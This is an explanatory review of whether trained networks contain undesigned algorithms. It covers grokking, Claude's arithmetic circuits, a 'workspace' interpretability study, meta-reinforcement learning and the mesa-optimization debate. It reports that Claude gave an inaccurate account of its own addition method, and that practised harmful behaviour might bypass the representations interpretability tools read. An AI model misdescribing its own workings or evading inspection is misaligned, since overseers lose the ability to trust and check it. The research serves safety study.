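A negative result covers only the kind of search that someone tested for. NicholasKees and janus point out that a test for whether a network proposes candidates shows only whether it proposes them in a format the method can detect. Positive results can also mislead. They note that probes that seemed to find the concept of king safety in AlphaZero's network might have picked up something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. Intervening on the network helps, although it is hard to change its estimate of king safety without changing much else.

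I think this reply rebuts the claim that the question is meaningless, but it leaves out part of what made the question interesting, because a network could pass the three-part test above without its search serving any single goal.

### Where the two sides disagree

Few researchers dispute that trained networks carry out computations nobody wrote. They disagree about whether training combines those computations into one coherent procedure, as in the small transformer that learned modular addition, or whether large models mostly learn many separate rules, as in Llama3-8B's arithmetic.

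If trained networks do develop coherent procedures, one of them might be a second learner. Supporters of this idea expect to find something in the activations that functions as value estimates and temporal-difference (TD) errors and works on tasks unlike those in training, whereas sceptics expect an agent that has learned to recognise which familiar task it is facing.

With search, the dispute is over whether a network that represents a future move also compares it with alternatives.

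People who agree that a network searches can still disagree about how extensive that search is. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats the fixed length of a single pass as a serious constraint on search, but accepts that a search could form across many passes of a language model.

The last dispute is about whether the builders would notice. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning in the largest current systems. If a search can take as many forms as NicholasKees and janus suggest, better tools alone may not close that gap, because researchers would also need to know what to look for.

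## Do trained networks contain algorithms nobody designed?

The best-understood example is a small transformer that learned clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4 or that the symbols stood for quantities. The main network, which had one layer, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

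The network turns the two numbers into angles and adds the angles, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

### Addition by rotation

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the degrees. It combines the cosines and sines using two identities from school trigonometry:

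cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 270 and 150 degrees, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of both 60 degrees (2 o'clock) and 300 degrees (10 o'clock). The second line gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which rules out 10 o'clock because the sine there is negative.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c matches the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, while 3 o'clock scores 0.87 and 8 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1. On a single circle of 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than the numbers next to it. The network widens this gap by using five circles. Moving up by one number covers 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113,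 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The network scores 113 candidates and picks the best, as any classifier with 113 labels does, and that alone doesn't count as search.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The waves alone were weak evidence that the network used them to compute its answers, so the researchers tested the effect of removing frequencies from its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except those five improved them, cutting the loss by 70 per cent. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing step closely followed a simple formula in the sines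 and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy didn't change and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

This is far stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the proposed algorithm can replace much of the network's real computation. The explanation is also more complete than most explanations of circuits.

The network first memorised the training pairs, during its first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the rotation algorithm, while its results on new pairs stayed poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped to almost 100 per cent, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues could see the algorithm forming because they already knew which five frequencies to look for, but test scores alone would have shown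 no sign of it for thousands of passes.

The networks never made the switch without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains the switch by comparing how efficient the memorising and rotation circuits are. This case supports the compression argument, since one general procedure replaced thousands of stored answers. But the task has a single neat solution, and Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks.

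Later research has found that this account doesn't apply to every network. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text) can learn modular addition by algorithms that don't rely on the trigonometric identities. Networks with different architectures can therefore learn different algorithms for the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studies other mathematical operations, because the waves are specific to modular addition. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also finds waves when a network adds four numbers instead of two, but says that it is still hard to explain fully how transformers and language models do modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in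 Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also combined waves through these identities.

### How Claude adds

A network trained only on addition might be a special case. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small commercial language models. The researchers traced how the model's internal features affected one another as it answered particular prompts, then changed some of those features to test their findings.

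For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel. One path approximates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other works out only the exact last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

This partly resembles the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, since neither path could give the answer alone. But the last-digit path is also part of the addition table that children memorise, and the model uses it for much more than explicit sums. For example, it helps the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model uses the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends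 in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it had added two two-digit numbers to get 95, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned this explanation from people's writing, while training had separately shaped the method it actually used. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence of what algorithm it contains, even for simple addition.

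### A common store for intermediate results

To solve harder problems, a network must keep the result of one step until the next step uses it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that Claude models keep many such results in a shared format, as patterns of activation tied to words the model could output. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, took the idea from global workspace theory. In that theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

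Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what a pattern of activation inclines the model to say. A small change in a middle layer alters the scores of possible next words, both at that point in the text and at later points. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text, by 1 in another and by 2 in a third, which averages 2. A direction that affects "spider" in only one unusual text would average out to almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues averaged effects of this kind over 1,000 texts. For each layer, they calculated

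J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at that layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the same calculation without J, and it works less well in earlier layers.

The lens assigns a direction to each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the patterns that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. These patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations.

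The first experiments tested whether the model reports what is in the J-space. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered "soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it answered "rugby". They then used a different method to find the model's representations of various concepts, and split each representation into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest, with the change scaled to the same size.

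A lens built from a model's future words should predict what the model says, so these results are not very surprising. The evidence on reasoning is more interesting. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changes the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

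The spider direction might contain a trace of "8", in which case swapping the animals would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. If the animal swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth in the network, but the animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's layers. In an example with a longer sequence, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49.

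Several parts of the model can read the same entry. When researchers replaced "France" with "China", the same swap changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

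### Work that bypasses the store

The model does much of its work without using these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it must have had another representation of the language that the swap didn't change.

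Line lengths gave a similar result. To break lines in the right place, a model has to count the characters it has written. When it was only continuing a text, no number appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text, across a range of layers. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on problems with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. Anthropic's public summary overstates these results by saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The model coped much better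 with school mathematics when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the missing store.

Nobody built this store into Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a model trained only to predict text, before the further training that makes a chatbot, though they don't know when it forms. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers invited by Anthropic, who differ on whether the finding was expected. The contributors from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible consciousness in AI, write that neither they nor Anthropic's team expected the results. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs a team at Google DeepMind, writes that he already suspected something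 similar, because if many circuits need to use a concept, it is efficient for all of them to write and read it in the same direction.

### Replication and criticism

Nanda and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using 25 texts to build the lens. He considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports weakly, in the expected direction. Tests on multilingual prompts worked, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says might be due to his team's mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. In problems with an unstated middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. The two concepts may be so closely related in Qwen that changing one partly changes the other, an explanation Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude.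 The evidence for stored intermediate steps is therefore good for Claude but still limited for other models.

The same group also found something unexpected. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens on ambiguous text, including puns and crossword clues. In one case, the researchers gave Qwen the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally it pointed out the pun, but when they steered its activations away from those tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens are part of a routine for working out what kind of text the model has been given. If so, this is another procedure that nobody designed or predicted. The evidence is preliminary, because steering can change a model's output just by disrupting it, and removing the tokens outright had little effect.

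Nanda also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and says the Jacobian lens mainly finds variables. The lens can show that 21, 42 and 49 appear in order, but not how the model gets from one to the next. Unlike the rotation account, which covers every step of a tiny network's calculation, the workspace account covers only some of the values that a very large network passes along.

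Gurnee and colleagues describe further limits of the lens. It can name only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. The lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't tell whether the store is absent there or the lens is failing. They also have no general way to predict which tasks will use the store. A harmful behaviour that a model had practised enough might bypass it, as line breaking does.

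Other objections concern the comparison with the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, are enthusiastic, but they note that the brain sustains its workspace through activity that loops back, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. The Eleos group adds that the paper doesn't show separate specialised modules for a workspace to connect. These objections are good reasons to be careful with the word "workspace", but they don't cast doubt on the result of swapping "spider" for "ant".

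### A choice based on reward

Training therefore commonly produces algorithms that nobody designed, in commercial models as well as toy ones. That makes a hidden search or a hidden learner less surprising, but it isn't evidence for either. Each step in the sums and the spider problem has one correct result, so the network doesn't have to weigh alternatives. The workspace experiments provide little evidence about planning, apart from a rhyme that Claude picks before it writes the line.

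One of them does involve something like reward. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a list of past choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch. After a happy outcome, the lens showed words such as "repeat" and the model chose A, while after a sad one, the lens showed words such as "switch" and the model chose B. Swapping the directions for those words between the two cases reversed both choices.

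This is the stay-or-switch rule from the game with two levers, and the prompt nearly stated it. A test with a single choice can't show whether the network also estimates values or computes anything like a TD error.

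## Can a recurrent network trained by reinforcement become a second reinforcement learner?

A series of choices is a better test than a single choice because the agent has time to improve. In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks on thousands of short games, each slightly different from the last. The networks got better at each new game as they played it, even though their weights were frozen. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls the method deep meta-reinforcement learning.

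The simplest game has two levers, each with a chance of paying out that stays fixed for an episode. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. At the start of each episode, a program picks both chances at random between 0 and 1 and hides them from the network, which then makes 100 pulls, choosing a lever each time. Before each pull, the network receives its last action, the reward that followed and the trial number. Its hidden state, the activations it carries from one pull to the next, resets when the episode ends.

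Over 20,000 episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Because the same weights have to serve every pair of levers, they can't store which lever is better, but they can store a way to find out. Wang and colleagues then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes, so any improvement had to come from the hidden state. When they trained networks without the reward input, performance stayed at chance, because the hidden state could record the network's choices but not their results.

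### What the hidden state has to store

If every payout chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for a lever that has won w times in n pulls is

(w + 1) / (n + 2)

Three wins in four pulls give 4/6, or 0.667. One win in four gives 2/6, or 0.333, and an untried lever gets 0.5. One win in one pull also gives 0.667, but that estimate is much less certain, so another pull would reveal more. To play well, a player therefore needs to keep count of the wins and losses for each lever, not just the estimates, which makes four numbers for two levers.

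Staying with a lever after a win and switching after a loss takes far less memory than keeping counts of wins and losses. Suppose lever A has just lost after three wins in a row, and lever B won once in four earlier pulls. A player following the stay-or-switch rule moves to B, whereas a player who keeps counts stays with A. The rule depends only on which lever was pulled last and whether it paid, so there are four possible situations, while 19 pulls can produce 1,540 different sets of counts. With random levers, the rule wins about 59 per cent of pulls in the long run, compared with 67 per cent for always choosing the better lever.

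Keeping counts is also a form of learning from reward. If V is a lever's estimate after n pulls and the next pull brings a reward r of 1 or 0, then

new V = V + (r − V) / (n + 3)

After three wins in four pulls, a loss lowers the estimate from 0.667 to 0.571, the same value the counts give for three wins in five. Pulling a lever doesn't lead to a new state, so the TD error reduces to r − V, and the learning rate, 1/(n + 3), shrinks as evidence accumulates. So when the levers' odds don't change, "it counts" and "it learns values from prediction errors" can describe the same behaviour.

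### How well the networks learned

When the levers' payout chances were independent of each other, Wang and colleagues' networks lost less reward than two standard methods. One, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout chance for each lever based on the results so far and pulls the lever with the highest draw. The other adds a bonus to rarely tried levers. The networks did slightly worse than the Gittins index, which weighs a lever's likely payout against the value of learning more about it. These results average the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so a typical run would have done worse.

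In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tried harder versions with up to 50 levers and 500 pulls. The table gives some of their average total rewards. "Greedy" is a player that keeps counts but always pulls the lever with the highest estimate.

| Game | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
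| 5 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With only ten pulls, the greedy player does about as well as anything else, so the comparison shows very little. With five levers and 100 pulls, the network clearly beats the greedy player. A player that stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss would earn only about 69, so the network must be using more of its history than the last result.

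In the largest game, the network scored well below the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate games played with the index, and it performed as well as the index did. The network could therefore implement a better learning algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Duan and colleagues also built small random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions, where an action affects what the agent can do next. Over 10 episodes in a new world, the network earned 156 points, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed method. Ten episodes are too few to estimate a world's 140 unknown quantities accurately, and they think the network did well in the short version because it stopped exploring sooner.

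### Learners fitted to their tasks

A learning algorithm that emerges from training can exploit regularities in the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of linked levers, whose chances of winning always add up to 1. Starting from a uniform prior, three wins in four pulls of lever A therefore give an estimate of 0.333 for lever B, even if B has never been pulled. These networks did better on linked levers than networks trained on independent levers, but worse on independent levers, presumably because they still treated a loss on one lever as evidence that the other was more likely to win.

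Networks trained on linked levers with reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 also performed well on the harder pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so they were not merely recognising a familiar pair. But the procedure they had learned still relied on the levers being linked, so it was general only within a family of tasks.

Another game had eleven levers and five pulls. One of the first ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which lever paid 5. On the first pull, an ordinary lever pays 1.4 on average and the eleventh pays 0.55. But a player who starts with the eleventh and then uses the lever it reveals averages 20.55 over the game, while a player who tries the ordinary levers one by one averages 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then went straight to the best one. Thompson sampling searched through the ordinary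 levers, even when given the correct odds.

In a fourth game, the chances drifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Results go out of date sooner when the chances drift quickly, so a good learner should give recent ones more weight in those episodes. Wang and colleagues fitted the network's choices with the update V + α(r − V), where α is a learning rate, and found that α was higher when the chances drifted quickly. The network also outperformed a learner that used this update with the best fixed α. The fit improved when they allowed for occasional random choices, which suggests that the network's rule was not exactly this update.

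The DeepMind group repeated the drifting game in 2018, using a version from research on people. The network's fitted learning rate rose and fell with the game's volatility while its weights stayed frozen. The fitted rates were also orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to train the weights, but this is weaker evidence of a second learner because one rate scales changes to an estimate of reward and the other scales changes to weights.

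### The two-step task

A model-based learner knows or learns where its actions lead and uses that knowledge to choose. Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-based learning from model-free learning, in which rewarded actions simply become more likely.

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the agent first chooses between two actions that lead to two rooms, here called red and blue. Action 1 leads to the red room 75 per cent of the time and to the blue room otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One room gives a reward nine times in ten and the other only once in ten, and the better room changes at random from episode to episode.

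Suppose the agent takes action 2 in the first round, ends up in the red room by the less likely route, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more inclined to repeat action 2, since a reward followed it. A model-based learner concludes that red is now 90 per cent likely to be the good room. The next visit to red should then pay 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, and the next visit to blue 0.18. Action 1 is therefore worth

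0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66

and action 2 only 0.34, so the agent should switch. The two kinds of learner also differ after an unlikely transition without a reward, when the model-free learner tends to switch and the model-based one tends to stay.

The network showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues call this surprising but note other interpretations. One simple interpretation is that the network follows the fixed rule "after a win in red or a loss in blue, take action 1; otherwise take action 2". This rule produces the model-based pattern without any lookahead. It works because the actions lead to the same rooms with the same probabilities in every episode, so training could have built that knowledge into the weights.

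In 2018, the group found that the network's choices depended on several earlier rounds, which ruled out one model-free explanation. But a network could still learn from reward without planning, by keeping a running belief about which room gives the reward and choosing the matching action out of learned habit.

The same experiments found that the network's prediction errors closely matched those of a planner. The researchers calculated the network's errors with the usual formula, using the value estimates that the training procedure required it to output at every step. The match therefore shows that the network's values reflected the structure of the task, but not that the hidden state itself computed temporal-difference errors.

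### The dispute over "out of thin air"

Matthew Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and worked on these experiments, later said in an interview that the group had started with one learning algorithm and another had emerged "out of thin air". The 2020 post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* brought his account to the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. By this account, the researchers hadn't set out to create a second learner, and three conditions are enough to produce one: a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement, and a series of related tasks. The post's author found this alarming and considered it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization.

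Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from "extremely basic RL theory". The agent can't see the levers' payout chances (partial observability), so the best policy must depend on what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies for the problems it trains on, so anyone should have predicted that the agent would try both levers and settle on the better one.

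Shah was willing to call the result a learning algorithm and agreed that the learning took place in the activations, but he objected to people changing their minds because of it. The post's author pointed out that nearly all the researchers had published on machine learning and still found the result surprising. Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists.

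Shah's argument is convincing about behaviour, and it makes second learners seem more common, since many useful tasks have something hidden that an agent must discover during the task. But training doesn't always succeed. In 2018, the DeepMind group trained 50 networks on a task where the agent had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures brought a reward after a single try. Only 14 reached top performance, though part of the difficulty was learning to keep looking at the simulated screen.

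Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, agreed with Shah. He wrote that the result gave no information about the network's internal structure, and so wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization. The post's author found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's own paper, which describes the two 2016 studies as the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, because the studies could be the closest candidates even if nobody had yet examined their networks carefully enough to tell whether they were mesa-optimizers.

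Shah's further claim that the research described only behaviour isn't quite right, because the DeepMind group had found units whose activity tracked the last action, the last reward and the value of the coming choice. In the drifting game, about 37 per cent of the units tracked volatility. But these were correlations, which don't show that the network used the information.

Another commenter suggested that the network might run a very simple heuristic, such as usually picking whichever image had brought the most reward in the last ten steps and occasionally picking at random. Someone replied that these networks do better than repeating the winner, and that meta-learning researchers usually claim, more specifically, that the hidden state keeps a summary of the evidence that is sufficient for the best possible play, such as the counts of wins and losses. They quoted a 2002 description of "compiling"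 a learning strategy in advance and loading it into an agent. On this view, training does the work of figuring out when to explore, which may take a great deal of look-ahead, and the finished network only updates its summary and reads off an action.

The post's author also doubted that the RL² network could find the exits of new mazes without doing something that could reasonably be called search. Shah answered that if "search" is defined that broadly, any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make this more or less likely.

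### Testing the Bayesian account

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs each task it might be facing by its probability given the evidence so far, then acts to get the most reward on average. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four games with two levers. They chose tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate exactly. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

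Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states of the recurrent network and the optimal agent. They recorded the network's hidden states during a game and gave the optimal agent the same pulls and rewards. When each lever either gives a reward or doesn't, the optimal agent keeps only counts of wins and losses. They trained a small additional network, φ, to translate each set of counts into a hidden state. If the recurrent network keeps counts, the translation should stay accurate as the game goes on. For example, when a win changes three wins and one loss into four wins and one loss, the recurrent network should move from φ's translation of the first set to its translation of the second. The recurrent network's output from a translated state should also match the optimal agent's choice. They also tested the opposite direction, translating hidden states into counts.

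The translations were accurate for nearly all the tasks, and the outputs agreed closely. But the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because even a recurrent network with random weights retains traces of its past inputs, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The same problem arises when a probe computes the answer itself.

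The matching outputs are better evidence. The researchers built hidden states from the counts, and the network's own output layer turned them into nearly the right choices, which comes close to an intervention. But the comparison covered only the few main directions of variation in the hidden state, so it could have missed other information the network held. The episodes were also only 20 steps long.

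Later work has mostly adopted this view of recurrent agents. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes the recurrent layer as estimating the state of a partly hidden environment and the output layer as acting on that estimate, a view very close to Shah's. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) treats learning a new task and coping with missing information as a single problem, in which the agent gathers evidence about something hidden that stays fixed. Botvinick and Wang themselves contributed to *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which builds a research programme in psychology on the finding that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learners.

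The match isn't perfect, though. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated the translation test on two levers. Networks with extra modules trained to make predictions had internal states closer to the optimal agent's than RL² networks had. Training on reward alone seems to produce a rougher version of the counts.

For these small games, there is good evidence that the trained network contains a second learner, which gathers information about a hidden task and changes its behaviour accordingly. Whether to call it a reinforcement learner is partly a matter of taste, since counting outcomes and correcting a value estimate are equivalent in the simplest case. There is no comparable evidence that this learner searches.

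### Was the second learner unnoticed?

Nobody wrote the procedure these networks use to choose between levers, but the designers supplied much of what it depends on, including a memory, the last reward as an input and a long series of related tasks.

It is harder to call the result unexpected, because Duan and colleagues set out to produce it in the same year. They wanted a fast reinforcement learning algorithm and trained a recurrent network to implement one instead of designing it by hand. They let the hidden state carry over between attempts at the same maze, so the agent could explore on its first attempt and use what it had found on the next. They called the method RL² because it uses one reinforcement learner to produce another.

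Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work, going back to 1990, in which recurrent networks kept improving on new tasks with their weights fixed. Those networks received the correct answer to the previous step instead of a reward. Botvinick's colleagues may well have been surprised when they first saw the effect, but by the time they published they were designing experiments to produce it. A 2026 survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, presents RL² as an established method in which a single network learns slowly through its weights and adapts quickly through its hidden state.

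Researchers also detected the learner, and anyone can see it working by freezing the weights and plotting the score within an episode. Finding out how it works took longer, and Mikulik and colleagues did so only for games simple enough to solve exactly.

Builders could more easily miss a second learner in an agent they had trained for some other purpose, especially if they looked only at its average score. The DeepMind group pointed out in 2018 that the network doesn't need a separate reward input, because it can use any signal that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice for a monkey. A game that displays the player's score would provide such a signal, even if nobody intended it to.

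## Do transformers and language models learn from reward inside their activations?

A language model often gets better at an unfamiliar task after a few examples in its prompt, even though its weights don't change. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers can do this by running an optimizer in their forward pass. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a construction for simplified transformers, whose layers can carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

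### Gradient descent made of attention

An attention layer scores how well each position in the input matches the others, then adds up information from them, weighted by those scores. Standard attention first uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention, a simplified version, uses the scores as they are.

Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the task is to predict the number paired with 3. An ordinary program could fit the rule y = wx by gradient descent. If it starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, one step sets w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 3.

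Linear attention gets the same prediction without ever storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input to get scores of 3 and 6, and uses them to weight the examples' outputs. The sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3. The two calculations always agree because

(η Σ yᵢxᵢ) x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

where η is the learning rate. The left side updates a weight and then applies it, and the right side is attention. The examples are still off by 1 and 2 after this step, so a second layer can do the same with those errors and move the prediction to 4.5. Further layers bring it closer to 6.

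According to He and colleagues, later research showed that training a one-layer linear transformer on problems like this produces nearly the same weights. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) consider the question fairly well settled for learning from examples with known answers. Trained transformers can carry out versions of gradient descent or solve the fitting problem directly by least squares.

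It is much less clear that language models do the same. The networks in these studies were trained almost entirely on regression problems in a fixed format, and many of the proofs depend on linear attention. A language model given some English words with their French translations may simply recognise that the task is translation, which it learned in training. A language model's answer can also change when someone shuffles the examples, whereas a gradient step on a set of examples gives the same result in any order. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is using gradient descent, since many steps of gradient descent and a direct least-squares solution give almost the same answer.

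### Possible, learnable and present

Similar questions arise for reinforcement learning, and they involve three separate claims. First, a transformer may be able to represent a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. Second, training on tasks with rewards may find such a setting. Third, an ordinary language model may contain such an algorithm even though nobody trained it for that purpose.

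None of these claims follows from the one before. Some setting of a transformer's weights would make it recite a particular telephone directory, but that is no reason to think any existing model can. The recurrent networks that learned to play with levers support the claim that training can produce this kind of learning in small games. The proofs about transformers mostly show what some setting of the weights could do.

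### How a layer can carry out a TD update

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Linear Attention* that a layer with standard softmax attention can carry out one TD update. They study policy evaluation, which means estimating each state's value for an agent with fixed behaviour.

The input lists the states the agent visited, one per column. Each column holds a description of the state, the reward that followed it and two slots that start at zero. The network stores its current estimate of the state's value, v, in one slot and the discounted estimate of the next state's value, γv′, in the other.

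The layer's weights combine these numbers as reward + γv′ − v, which is the TD error. Attention then determines which errors change which estimates. Each state attends most strongly to columns whose descriptions resemble its own, and the layer adds up the errors from those columns in proportion:

new v(s) = v(s) + Σ K(sₖ, s) δₖ

Here δₖ is the TD error for step k of the record, sₖ is the state where that step began, and K is how strongly s attends to sₖ. A second attention calculation, running in parallel, multiplies each change in value by γ and passes the result to the column of the preceding state. The next layer can then repeat the update.

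Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B without a reward, then gets a reward of 1 for returning to A. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and each state attends only to columns for the same state. In the first layer, the error at B is 1, so B's value rises to 1 while A's stays at 0. In the second, the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so A's value rises to 0.9. In the third, the error at B is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.81, so B's value rises to 1.81. With more layers, the estimates approach 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B, the correct values for an agent that repeats this loop forever.

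The network therefore makes one update per layer, using the same record each time. Xie and colleagues set the weights of a 15-layer transformer by hand and tested it on 300 random tasks. Its estimates became more accurate as the record got longer, although the weights were the same for every task.

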